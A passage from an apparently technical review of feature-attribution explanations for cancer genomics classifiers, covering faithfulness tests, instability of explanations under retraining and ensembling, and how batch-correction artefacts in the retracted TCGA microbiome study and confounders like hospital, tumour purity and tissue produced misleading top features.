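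The framework repeatedly divides the patients into training and test groups at random, so each method explains a series of models. It then converts every patient's scores into ranks. This makes methods with different scales comparable and limits the influence of small fluctuations in the raw scores, but it discards the size of the scores. Three genes with scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.04 in one patient have the same ranks as three with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 in another, although only the first patient's prediction depends mainly on one gene. Metsch lists preserving magnitude as future work.

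DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and integrated gradients performed consistently well on the different kinds of data, while other methods were much more variable. This is a reason to choose one of these four for a gene expression classifier, and it agrees with the 15-cancer benchmark, where DeepSHAP came first. It is weaker evidence that their scores are faithful on gene expression in particular. The four methods are closely related and all measure differences from a baseline, so they would tend to share the same errors on correlated genes. Variation between splits of the patients can also come from the models, which differ with each split, and a faithful method ought to reproduce those differences.

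Metsch also proposes combining several methods by majority vote, and tested this on a large collection of electrocardiograms. The combined explanations highlighted features that cardiologists consider relevant, and they differed between correct and false alarms, which could help developers find a model's faults. Voting reduces errors specific to one method, but it will not remove an error caused by an unsuitable baseline that most of the methods share.

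### Tested and assumed

The best direct evidence is limited to shallow networks and logistic regressions trained on gene expression, where masking the genes that integrated gradients ranks highest for a patient damages the prediction far more than masking random genes. For DeepSHAP, the closest equivalent is a test in which Withnell and colleagues reversed the three most important of their network's 128 internal numbers. This checks the ranking of those numbers, not of the genes. A counterfactual is confirmed if the classifier assigns the altered sample to a different category, but only for that sample.

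Many measures exist for wider testing. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. Yet the 15-cancer benchmark, the largest comparison of attribution methods on expression data described so far, scored the methods only on survival-related genes, database entries and stability. None of the three shows whether a gene's score matches its effect on the model's output. Stability is a poor substitute for testing this directly. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 attribution methods on photographs and medical images and found that the more robust methods were not consistently more faithful to the model.

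On 33 cancer types, the logistic regression's global gene list described the model less well than random genes did, although developers who publish such lists usually assume that they describe the model. These developers also assume that results from networks with one or two layers hold for deeper networks, and that results on gene expression hold for methylation or mutations.

Bontonou and colleagues calculated their scores only for samples that the models classified correctly, so the published averages don't cover explanations of errors, which a person checking a model needs most. Their data also had between 36 and 1,095 samples per cancer type. The rarest type makes up about 0.4% of the total, so explanations could fail for every patient who has it without visibly changing the average.

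## Whether explanations survive retraining

As the example of genes G and H showed, equally accurate classifiers can rely on different genes, so even faithful explanations may change when researchers retrain a model. Several groups have retrained real networks to find out how much the explanations change.

### Where the changes come from

Explanations can change for several reasons, which call for different tests:

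| Source of change | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Retrain on the same patients with a new random seed | Average over several networks |
| Choice of patients | Retrain on resampled patients | Recruit more patients |
| Random sampling inside the explanation method | Explain the same trained network again | Draw more samples |

DeepLIFT, unlike LIME, KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP, doesn't use random sampling, so with a fixed baseline, any change in its scores after retraining comes from the network.

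The variances of independent sources of variation add. Suppose a gene's score has a standard deviation of 0.03 from rerunning the explanation and 0.04 from retraining the network. The total standard deviation is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Drawing four times as many samples for the explanation halves the 0.03 to 0.015 but lowers the total only to 0.043, because retraining causes most of the variation.

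Studies by Ein-Dor and colleagues and by Łukaszuk and Krawczuk showed how much gene lists depend on which patients are chosen. Starting weights are mainly a problem for neural networks. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty has one best set of weights, and training should reach it from any starting point. A deep network can end up with many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well.

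### P-NET

The most thorough test of starting weights concerns P-NET, introduced in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). P-NET predicts whether a prostate cancer is primary or has become metastatic and resistant to hormone treatment. Its inputs indicate whether each gene in the tumour is mutated, present in extra copies or deleted. Each hidden unit stands for a gene or a biological pathway, and the connections between units follow a public database of pathways. Researchers can therefore read the hidden units' DeepLIFT scores as the importance of named genes and pathways.

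The network learned from 1,013 tumours, 333 of them metastatic, and reached an AUC of 0.93. In two other groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of primary and 80% of metastatic tumours. Its highest-ranked genes included *AR*, which codes for the male hormone receptor, and *TP53*, both known to be involved in metastatic prostate cancer.

*MDM4* was a less expected result, so Elmarakeby and colleagues tested it in the laboratory. In a screen of 17,255 gene sequences, overproducing *MDM4* made prostate cancer cells more resistant to the hormone-blocking drug enzalutamide. Disabling the gene slowed the cells' growth. A drug that blocks its protein worked better on cells with an intact *TP53* gene, which makes sense because *MDM4* normally inhibits *TP53*. Few attribution results have such good experimental support. However, the experiments tested one gene, and the paper's other rankings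 came from a network trained with one pair of random seeds.

### Fifty more training runs

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times on the same patients, changing only the seeds. Their version had 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways in six layers. The new networks predicted about as well as the original. Many units kept similar scores, but a significant number did not. In layers 5 and 6, the published network's top-ranked unit ranked second in the new ones.

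The small drop from first to second place suggests that the top of P-NET's ranking is fairly dependable. But the seed has no biological meaning, so where the published scores differ from those produced by other seeds, there is no reason to prefer the published ones.

Explanations of DTox, a similar network that predicts whether chemical compounds are toxic, were much less stable. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained it, the correlations between scores from different runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. At −0.98, two networks ranked their units in almost exactly opposite order. A typical pair may have agreed better than that.

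The researchers also reviewed 25 networks with architectures based on biological knowledge. Only BIOS had been trained repeatedly, and only DTox's explanations had been compared with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

### High scores without information

A hidden unit may score highly because of its position in the network. Retraining alone cannot reveal this problem, but shuffled labels help detect it. Fortelny and Bock (2020) demonstrated the problem with a simulation in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*. They connected one hidden unit to two units in the layer below and another to eight, and made all the inputs equally predictive. The unit with eight connections received the higher weight because more information passed through it.

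Esser-Skala and Fortelny looked for the same effect in P-NET using two kinds of artificial data. In one, they marked every gene as mutated and amplified in every metastatic tumour, and as normal in every primary tumour. Each gene then predicted the outcome perfectly, so nothing in the data justified scoring one above another. Yet scores differed clearly between units, and the same units scored highly across retrained networks. The top units in the real data scored far above this control, but many others scored at or below it.

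In the other control, the researchers kept the real genetic data but labelled the tumours "metastatic" or "primary" at random. The networks could not predict these labels for new patients (AUC close to 0.5). Their hidden units still received scores about as large as those from the real labels, and the scores were again consistent across networks. They had a correlation of 0.48 with the real-label scores, compared with 0.25 for the control with perfect inputs.

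With both real and shuffled labels, a unit's score closely followed both the number of other units that feed into it, directly or indirectly, and the number of shortest routes through the network that pass through it. P-NET adjusts its scores for the number of direct connections, but this evidently doesn't correct for a unit's place in the network as a whole.

The networks trained on shuffled labels had learned nothing that held for new patients, but their explanations were stable. This is evidence against the proposal in the 15-cancer benchmark to use stability as a stand-in for biological validity. But it is unclear from the article whether each network received a fresh shuffle. If they were all trained on the same shuffled labels, their explanations may have agreed partly because the networks fitted the same chance patterns.

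The finding also applies only to hidden units in networks with uneven connections. In an ordinary network, every gene connects to every unit in the first hidden layer, so no gene starts with more connections than another.

### Subtracting the control

To correct for position, Esser-Skala and Fortelny averaged each unit's score over the retrained networks, did the same for the networks with shuffled labels, put both sets of averages on a common scale and subtracted:

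corrected score = average score with real labels − average score with shuffled labels

*AR* remained far above its control. *MDM4* also had a positive corrected score, in line with the laboratory results. *TP53* fell below its control, so its corrected score was negative.

The network would probably have given *TP53* a high score whether or not the gene mattered, so the score is not evidence of its importance. *TP53* may still be important in prostate cancer, since other research has linked it to metastatic disease. The control may also reflect how often a gene is mutated, as well as its position in the network. Shuffling the labels doesn't change how many patients have a mutation in each gene, and a gene that is often mutated has more opportunities to affect the output. Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*,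 found that a simulated gene with no link to the outcome ranked higher in P-NET the more often it was mutated, although all the scores were close to zero. Subtracting the control may therefore lower *TP53*'s score partly because the gene is often mutated.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET to predict metastasis separately in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, using 717 to 1,668 tumours of each type. The raw scores were similar across the four cancers, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.83. After correction, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47. The researchers conclude that the corrected scores are more specific to each disease.

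The high correlations between the raw rankings could have led someone to report a common mechanism of metastasis when much of the similarity came from the network. The low correlations after correction are harder to interpret, because removing a shared bias lowers the correlation between cancers whether what remains is real biology or noise. Two sets of pure noise would have a correlation near 0. A better test would be whether the corrected rankings place the known genes for each cancer higher than the raw rankings do.

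### Training for stability

Some instability arises because parts of a network are interchangeable. Fortelny and Bock repeatedly trained a simulated network in which two hidden units carried the same information. When one unit received a high weight, the other tended to receive a low one (correlation −0.79), much like genes G and H in the earlier example.

They then used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Because either unit may be missing at the next step, the network learns to use both. The correlation between the two weights rose to 0.99. In a larger network that recognises activated immune cells, switching off 10% of the units raised the median correlation between training runs from 0.737 to 0.912, while the median AUC barely changed, from 0.984 to 0.982.

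Selby and colleagues list dropout and weight decay, which keeps weights small, as common remedies for instability in pathway-based networks. Dropout, like an L2 penalty, spreads the scores over more units, so the list of important units gets longer.

### Networks without built-in pathways

Ordinary networks also produce different rankings when retrained. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, trained networks on proteins, fats and other small molecules from lung cancer cells, some of which they had infected with influenza. The top-ranked molecules usually stayed in the upper part of the SHAP ranking, but some that ranked among the most important in one run fell below the median in another. Others ranked low in most runs but occasionally came near the top, so a researcher who trained the network only once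 could easily have reported one of them as a discovery.

The researchers also added random numbers to the data as if they were extra molecules. The more of these fake molecules they added, up to 4,000, the less the ranking of the real molecules resembled the original. This is a concern for gene expression classifiers, whose inputs may include thousands of genes unrelated to the outcome. The study had only 60 samples in one dataset and 120 in the other, so its results may overstate the problem for larger cohorts.

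*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports more encouraging results from data on interferon beta, an immune signalling protein. It scales each gene's rank to between 0 and 1 and measures the standard deviation of that rank across random seeds. For most groups of genes, the median standard deviation was about 0.10 with integrated gradients and 0.12 to 0.16 with DeepSHAP, compared with about 0.28 for unrelated rankings.

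Those rankings are much more stable than chance, but a standard deviation of 0.10 is still 1,000 places in a list of 10,000 genes. Genes at the top may vary less. If they don't, a list of the top 50 could change almost completely from run to run while the ranking as a whole looked fairly stable. Integrated gradients was more stable than DeepSHAP in every group of genes, but DeepSHAP was the most stable method in the 15-cancer benchmark. Which method is more stable may therefore depend on the data.

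### Accuracy does not pick the best explanation

Janizek, Dincer and colleagues tested whether to trust the most accurate model when several training runs give different explanations. Their study, *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response*, was a 2021 preprint that later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. They created 240 datasets and chose the genes that determined the outcome in each, so they knew the right answer. Some datasets had independent features, others had groups of correlated features, and the rest used real expression data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The outcomes ranged from simple sums to combinations in which genes mattered only together.

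One study compared five ways of ranking genes, including SHAP applied to neural networks and to boosted decision trees. When the features were independent and the outcome was a simple sum, every method found the right genes. When the outcome was more complicated, SHAP did better than the three linear methods. When the features had the correlations found in real leukaemia data, all five methods tended to do poorly.

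Janizek and colleagues then took two of the datasets with correlated features and trained 20 models of each of three kinds, every time on a resampled version of the data. They correlated each model's error on test data with how well its explanation recovered the true genes. A negative correlation means that more accurate models had better explanations:

| Outcome depends on | All 60 models | Elastic net | Neural network | Boosted trees |
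|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | −0.77 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Products of features | −0.82 | −0.11 | −0.22 | 0.13 |

Over all 60 models, accuracy was strongly linked to recovery of the true genes, because the kinds of model that predicted better also recovered more of those genes. Within each kind, the link was weak and not statistically significant. With only 20 models of each kind, a correlation would need to be stronger than about 0.44 to count as significant, so a moderate link remains possible. The results do show that accuracy can help researchers choose between a neural network and boosted trees, but is a poor guide to which of 20 neural networks to explain.

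Miller and colleagues found in their simulations that better-performing P-NET models were also more stable. This is compatible with Janizek and colleagues' result. Miller and colleagues varied signal strength and the number of patients, and better data improve both accuracy and stability. Janizek and colleagues compared models trained on resampled versions of the same data, where the differences in accuracy were partly due to chance.

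An explanation may become more accurate without the predictions improving. Inherited mutations in *BRCA2* increase the risk that prostate cancer will spread. When Miller and colleagues gave P-NET data on inherited mutations as well as tumour mutations, *BRCA2* rose from 388th to 78th among 4,854 genes, but the predictions did not improve.

### What averaging removes

Janizek and colleagues' solution, EXPRESS, is to train many models of the best kind and explain them as an ensemble. In the simulations based on leukaemia data, ensembles recovered significantly more of the true genes than single models did, and their results varied less.

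To see why, suppose a gene's score in one model is the sum of three parts:

score = signal + shared bias + random error

The random error differs from model to model and is as likely to be positive as negative. Averaging M models with independent errors divides the error's standard deviation by √M, so a standard deviation of 0.10 shrinks to 0.02 with 25 models and 0.01 with 100. Averaging doesn't change the signal or the shared bias, because both are the same in every model. If a gene's attribution is 0.05 too high in every model, it will still be 0.05 too high in the average of 1,000 models.

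P-NET's architecture favors well-connected units each time the network is trained, so Esser-Skala and Fortelny needed a control as well as repeated training. Chance patterns in the patients also persist across models, which is why an ensemble trained on one cohort can't replace a second cohort. Resampled versions of one cohort contain many of the same people, so if a gene happens to be linked to survival in that cohort, most of the models will use it.

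The averaging must also come before the analyst takes absolute values. If a useless gene scores 0.02 in half of the models and −0.02 in the other half, its average is 0. If the analyst takes absolute values first, the average is 0.02, and adding more models will not reduce it.

Bensmail's objection that an averaged gene list may not describe any actual model doesn't apply when the classifier itself averages the raw scores of its member networks. The average of the networks' Shapley values or integrated gradients then exactly equals the explanation of the combined classifier, provided they all use the same baseline. This is because both methods are linear in the model's output, so averaging before or after explaining gives the same result. The averaged explanation is therefore faithful if a hospital uses the whole ensemble, but not if it uses only one of the networks.

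Janizek and colleagues used EXPRESS to predict which pairs of drugs work better together than their separate effects would suggest. The data came from other researchers' tests of about 130 drug pairs on tumour cells from 285 leukaemia patients. Janizek's team added boosted-tree models until the explanations stopped changing, which took 100 models. Many of the top genes were related to how far the leukaemia cells had matured. One of these, *MEIS1*, had the second strongest link with the predictions among 15,377 genes.

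To check this, the researchers used lists of genes that distinguish immature from mature blood cells in a separate dataset. Some drug pairs worked better together in immature leukaemias and others in mature ones. This supports the finding about maturity without relying on SHAP, but the drug responses came from the same patients as before, so it is not a replication in new patients.

### Reporting ties and intervals

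Averaging scores across networks improves the gene list by including both of two interchangeable genes, but their order is still arbitrary. Suppose each network gives a score of 1 to either G or H at random and 0 to the other. Both genes then average about 0.5. With 25 networks, each average has a standard deviation of 0.10, so G may rank slightly ahead in one ensemble and H in the next.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that in this situation no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. A faithful ranking has to put G first for a model that relies more on G, and H first for one that relies more on H, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves G and H tied,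 which makes it incomplete.

Their solution is to average the importance scores of at least 25 models and report a tie when the difference between two features is too small to trust. The number of models needed to establish an order is

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true average difference between the two scores and σ is its standard deviation from model to model. The constant is 1.645 squared, which corresponds to a 5% chance of getting the order wrong. If Δ is 0.01 and σ is 0.05, an analyst needs 68 models. If Δ is 0.001, she needs 6,775, and for most purposes it would be more sensible to call the genes tied. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

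Reporting an interval for each gene would also show readers which differences to ignore. The simplest approach is to retrain the model many times and give the range that contains, say, 90% of the gene's scores. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes intervals for individual predictions by models made of decision trees, and uses them to separate important features that are robust from those that are fragile. Its experiments compare them with the variation from retraining on resampled data. That comparison is essential, because an interval that leaves out this variation could make an arbitrary ranking look precise. Even an interval based on retraining shows only random variation, so a bias shared by all the models will shift the interval without widening it.

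### Several kinds of explanation

To give richer explanations than single-gene scores alone, Ciaperoni, Lalli and colleagues (2026) present ILLUME+ in *Explainable AI for Cancer Drug Response Prediction*. It produces gene scores, if-then rules and pairs of interacting genes. They trained boosted trees to predict whether cancer cell lines are sensitive or resistant to each of 20 drugs, using about 500 cell lines per drug. They first filtered more than 18,000 genes down to between 700 and 2,700 for each drug.

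ILLUME+ compresses a cell line's gene readings into 96 numbers, each based on at most two genes, then fits a small decision tree or logistic regression that imitates the classifier. The paths through the tree become rules. For the drug alisertib, one rule predicts "not resistant" if *GABRB1* is at or below a certain level and *E2F1* is above another. To find interacting genes, the researchers calculate how often two genes appear in the same rule compared with what chance would produce:

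lift = P(both genes) / (P(gene 1) × P(gene 2))

If one gene appears in 10% of the rules, another in 20% and both together in 6%, the lift is 0.06 / (0.10 × 0.20) = 3. For all 20 drugs, the pairs with the highest lift shared more biological pathways than the pairs with the lowest. Rankings based on SHAP's interaction scores showed the same pattern for only 40% of the drugs. ILLUME+ also ranked the drugs' known targets higher than SHAP and LIME did, although the researchers had chosen the 20 drugs because their targets had survived the filter.

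Ciaperoni and colleagues describe their gene scores as more stable than those from SHAP and LIME, but they measured stability across similar samples, not across retrained models. Using one trained classifier, they compared the explanation for each cell line with those for the most similar cell lines that had the same prediction. A method that gave every cell line the same scores would do perfectly on this test, even if its explanations were useless. Their method, ILLUME+, also has an advantage because its training penalises abrupt changes between similar samples.

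Agreement among the scores, rules and gene pairs would not show that they survive retraining, because they all describe the same classifier. The researchers had most of what they needed to test this, since they had trained three kinds of boosted trees for each drug, whose predictions largely agreed, but they explained only one kind. Applying ILLUME+ to all three kinds would show whether models with similar predictions also yield the same rules.

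## Whether the highlighted features come from the tumour or from data handling

A faithful and stable explanation can still highlight a feature unrelated to cancer if sample collection or processing introduced a pattern that predicts the label, as in the earlier example of one hospital's storage method. The best-documented real case involves microbes.

### Microbes in 33 types of cancer

In 2020, Poore, Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that different cancers contain different microbes, and that a classifier could identify most cancers from microbial DNA and RNA alone. They used 17,625 samples from TCGA. TCGA's laboratories sequenced the samples to study human tissue, but sequencing picks up any DNA or RNA present, so some of the reads (short stretches of sequence) could come from bacteria or viruses.

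The researchers took the reads that TCGA's software had failed to match to the human genome. They used the program Kraken to compare these reads with 59,974 microbial genomes, which gave each sample a count for each of 1,993 genera, or groups of related species. They then adjusted the counts to remove differences between sequencing centres, and trained a separate model to distinguish each cancer from all the others. According to Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), who re-analysed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate.

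### Human DNA counted as bacteria

A human read may fail to match the reference genome because it is of poor quality, carries a mutation, or comes from a region missing from older versions of the reference. Gihawi and colleagues compared the unmatched reads from 1,255 samples of bladder, breast, and head and neck cancer with a newer, complete human genome and found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample.

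Human reads could match bacteria because many bacterial genomes in the database were unfinished drafts, and some drafts contain human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so Kraken could only assign a human read to a microbe or leave it unassigned.

In one bladder tumour, the original study counted 327,985 reads from the genus *Streptococcus*. Gihawi and colleagues found only one such read when they used a database that contained the human genome and only complete bacterial genomes. They also compared the tumour's reads with a database of all the *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016, including drafts, and 98.1% of the reads that matched were human. Across the bladder samples, 98.5% of the original counts of ten or more were at least ten times too high.

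### A virus that no tumour contained

The adjustment for sequencing centre caused a separate error that matters more for explanations. In the model for adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, the most important feature was *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infect crustaceans. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from it, and that sample had two reads and was not one of the 79 adrenocortical tumours. Yet after the adjustment, 71 of the 79 tumours had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low.

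A decision tree can exploit this with one rule that classifies a sample as adrenocortical carcinoma if the value is 3.078874655 or less. The rule finds 90% of these tumours and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other samples. About half of the flagged samples are mistakes because the cancer is rare, but the rule has already narrowed 17,625 samples to 148. *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) reports that the virus had an importance score of 9,431 in this model, almost ten times that of the next feature.

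Something similar happened with the bacterial genus *Thiorhodospira* in models that separate chromophobe kidney cancer from normal kidney tissue. Of the 92 samples, 85 had no reads from it, and the other seven (four tumours and three normal samples) had one read each. After the adjustment, the values for tumours and normal tissue hardly overlapped, and *Thiorhodospira* became the top feature in several of the models.

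To find out how much accuracy the adjustment alone could produce, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, so a classifier could learn nothing from the raw counts. They replaced the zeros with the adjusted values from the original study and trained models using the original code. The median model found 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 models were at least as accurate as those in the original study.

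The adjustment, Voom-SNM, starts with Voom, a transformation designed for gene expression, where most genes have at least some reads. Voom turns every zero into another number. SNM then shifts the numbers to remove technical differences, such as those between sequencing centres. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, point out that the data for ten cancer types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the University of North Carolina, so a shift for that centre also distinguishes those cancers from the rest. This can't be the whole explanation, because the shift doesn't distinguish the ten cancers from one another. Gihawi and colleagues say they don't know exactly where the adjustment went wrong.

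The models in this case were boosted decision trees, which can use any consistent difference between groups, however small. Poore and colleagues had dismissed a difference of 0.006 in the adjusted *Hepandensovirus* values as insignificant. A neural network might overlook such a small gap in unscaled data because it responds to the size of its inputs, but developers usually rescale every feature to the same spread before training. If a feature's standard deviation is 0.003, rescaling it to 1 turns a gap of 0.006 into a gap of 2, which a network can easily learn.

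### The defence

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, defended the original study, which several of them had written. They note that Voom-SNM never received the cancer types as input. To check whether it had distorted the results anyway, they trained models separately on data from each of seven sequencing centres, some on raw counts and some on adjusted counts. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate, and the genera they relied on overlapped more than expected by chance. Both performed much worse when the labels were scrambled.

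The comparison within centres is a sensible test, and it suggests that something besides the adjustment also predicts cancer type, though not necessarily bacteria. The raw counts included many human reads, which may differ between cancers, for instance if a centre sequenced some types more deeply than others. The test with scrambled labels can't distinguish an artefact that tracks the real labels from a biological signal, because scrambling would reduce accuracy to chance in either case. Neither test explains how classifiers trained on a table of zeros could be accurate.

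Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human contamination in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes they checked (about 1%). Removing all 145 affected genera did not make the models less accurate. They argue that their critics found fewer microbes mainly because the critics filtered out human reads with a reference genome that didn't exist when the original study came out. That is a fair reply to the charge of carelessness, but reads that match a better human genome were probably never bacterial.

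Even 1% can cause large errors. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, explain that the contaminating sequences are usually repeats, which occur in many places in the human genome. A single copy in a bacterial genome can therefore match tens of thousands of human reads.

The strongest part of the defence is a new analysis in which Sepich-Poore and colleagues ran their critics' procedure on 15,512 TCGA samples and kept 294 genera, mostly ones with known links to humans. Models trained on raw counts from single centres still distinguished cancer types better than chance. This supports a weaker claim than the original one of near-perfect classification.

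### Retraction and re-analysis

*Nature* retracted the original article on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. By then other papers had cited it 610 times, according to Retraction Watch. The notice refers to an expert review, which found that the evidence no longer supported some of the conclusions. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* reports that a paper on prognosis and drug response that used the same framework was also retracted in 2025.

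Ge and colleagues extended the re-analysis to 5,734 whole genomes from 25 cancer types. They left out TCGA's RNA samples because the laboratories had captured RNA by its long tail, which bacterial RNA lacks, so any bacterial reads in those samples are almost certainly contaminants. Half of the original counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. They found no evidence of a microbial community in any cancer type, but they did find many reads from human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, in 50 of 64 cervical tumours. This positive control shows that their method can detect a microbe that is present.

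Data from outside TCGA support the same conclusion. Gihawi, Wood and Clark (2025), in *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, examined 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer from the Genomics England collection and found that only colorectal tumours had clearly distinct microbes. *Microbiome analysis of 940 lung cancers in never-smokers* found no clinically relevant associations.

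Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to the idea that cancer types have distinct microbes. In *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, they compared the microbes that Sepich-Poore's team and Ge's team each found in 24 cancer types. For about 20 of these types, the two teams' results resembled each other more than they resembled the results for other cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the differences between cancers come from biology rather than data processing.

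The agreement between the two teams makes a software error less likely, but it doesn't show that the bacteria came from the tumours. Both teams analysed sequences from the same TCGA samples, so bacteria that got into a sample at the hospital or sequencing centre would appear in both sets of results. Dohlman, Arguijo Mendoza and colleagues found that contaminating species in TCGA differ from one sequencing centre to another. Ma and colleagues found that both teams detected HPV well but were poor at detecting *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer and hepatitis B virus in liver cancer.

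Whether some tumours have characteristic microbes of their own is still in dispute, but the near-perfect classifiers have no serious evidence behind them.

### When the top feature looks wrong

The feature rankings helped expose the error. Gihawi and colleagues write that they examined the models more closely because key features included microbes that do not live in humans. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer also report that the top feature for bladder cancer was a genus of bacteria found on seaweed, for prostate cancer a genus from hydrothermal vents, and for cervical cancer a genus of viruses that infects grapevines.

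The explanation was faithful, since the adrenocortical model did rely on *Hepandensovirus*. It would probably also have been stable. The feature had the same value in 71 of 79 tumours, so a new model trained on almost any sample of these patients would rely on it too. Because the ranking was faithful, it could help readers find the fault, but only if they doubted the result. The rankings were available online, yet more than a dozen later studies used the flawed data.

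This kind of error would not stand out in a list of human genes. If an adjustment had introduced the same kind of artificial pattern into the data for a rarely active gene, its name at the top of the list would have looked ordinary, and a literature search might well have linked it to cancer. Even the flawed microbiome data produced one convincing result. The top feature for liver cancer was *Orthohepadnavirus*, the genus that includes hepatitis B virus, a known cause of the disease.

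### Hospitals, purity and tissue

Gene expression and methylation readings depend on where and when a laboratory processed the sample, a problem known as a batch effect. Suppose that two hospitals contribute breast tumours, and a gene has these average readings:

| | Luminal A | Basal-like |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Hospital 2 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose a gene's average measured level differs by 1 between two subtypes and by 2 between two hospitals. If both hospitals send both subtypes, an analyst can compare tumours within each hospital and find the true difference of 1. But if hospital 1 sends only luminal A tumours, averaging 5, and hospital 2 sends only basal-like ones, averaging 8, the subtypes appear to differ by 3. Subtracting each hospital's average would remove the real difference along with the false one. No adjustment can separate the two effects when each subtype comes from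 a different hospital.

Tumour purity, the proportion of a sample's cells that are cancerous, causes a similar problem. Suppose a sample contains only immune cells and cancer cells, and a gene's expression level is 10 in immune cells and 0 in cancer cells. The level measured in the whole sample will be 2 if 80% of the cells are cancerous and 6 if 40% are. It triples even though expression within each type of cell is the same. A DNA site that is methylated in every cancer cell and in no other cell would have methylation levels of 0.8 and 0.4 in the same two samples, which are the samples' purities.

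A tumour sample's purity, the proportion of its cells that are cancerous, can depend on which piece of tissue the surgeon or pathologist took. It can also reflect biology, since immune cells may affect the course of the disease. An explanation that highlights immune genes could therefore reflect either sampling or biology. Checking whether the same genes rank highly among samples of similar purity would help to distinguish the two.

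Tissue of origin can also stand in for the label. *Systematic identification of pan-cancer single-gene expression biomarkers in drug high-throughput screens* (Kutkaite, Avar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 778 cancer cell lines from 29 cancer types, tested with 385 drugs. Cell lines from blood cancers often respond to lower doses than those from solid tumours. A model given only a cell line's tissue can therefore appear to predict drug response well, and so can a model that infers the tissue from gene expression.

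The researchers corrected each gene's reading for tissue:

z = (reading − average in that tissue) / standard deviation in that tissue

They also scored the models with a correlation weighted to remove the advantage of knowing the tissue. The tissue-only models then did no better than chance. Models using corrected gene readings did slightly better than those using uncorrected ones, typically by 0.048 in correlation.

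The correction improved accuracy slightly but changed the explanations almost completely. Of the genes in the models' top tens, 94.7% appeared there only after the correction. *SLFN11*, an established marker of sensitivity to drugs that damage DNA, rose by a median of 6,078 places in the rankings and also stood out in a second collection of cell lines. The models were ridge regressions (linear models with an L2 penalty), but a deep network given the uncorrected readings could use the same tissue information.

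Correcting for tissue can also remove useful information. Imatinib targets a protein produced by a gene fusion characteristic of chronic myeloid leukaemia. Cancer type predicted the response to imatinib well, but Kutkaite and colleagues found no such relationship within cancer types. Cancer type is a proxy here for the gene fusion that makes the drug work, so a model can validly use it, though the model's gene list may be uninformative.

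### Gene profiles as name tags

Deep networks can bypass the biology in their inputs even when there is no confounder. Çandır, Kuru and colleagues (2026), in *One-hot news*, studied five deep-learning models that predict how well two drugs work together against a cancer cell line. Each model receives a description of the drugs and the activity of hundreds or thousands of genes in the cell line. The researchers replaced all of this with one-hot codes, which are lists of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the drug or cell line, much like a name tag. They then retrained the models on the same data:

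| Model | Genes per cell line | Cell lines | Change in performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSynergy | 3,984 | 39 | 0.91% |
| DeepDDS | 954 | 31 | 1.08% |
| MatchMaker | 972 | 162 | 3.11% |
| MARSY | 4,639 | 75 | 6.4% |
| JointSyn | 2,087 | 34 | 0.59% |

The measure is AUC for DeepDDS and mean squared error for the other models. MARSY's performance changed the most, and it was better without its biological inputs.

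DeepSynergy's dataset has 23,052 combinations but only 39 cell lines, so each gene profile recurs about 590 times. The network can use the profile to recognise the cell line and then predict from how that line responded to other drug pairs. Any small set of genes that distinguishes the 39 lines is enough for this, whether or not those genes affect drug response.

Çandır and colleagues tested what this does to explanations by simulating drugs and cell lines with known answers. Each drug had 150 features and each cell line 200, and 50 features of each determined the outcome. One dataset reused 50 drugs and 50 cell lines in many combinations, while in the other no drug or cell line appeared twice. They trained neural networks on both and ranked the features with integrated gradients. The published overlap scores for the strongest L1 penalty, when the test used new pairings of familiar drugs,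 convert to roughly these numbers of true features in the top 50:

| | First drug | Second drug | Cell line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 17 | 17 | 13 |
| Drugs and cell lines repeat | 17 | 19 | 16 |
| Nothing repeats | 44 | 45 | 45 |

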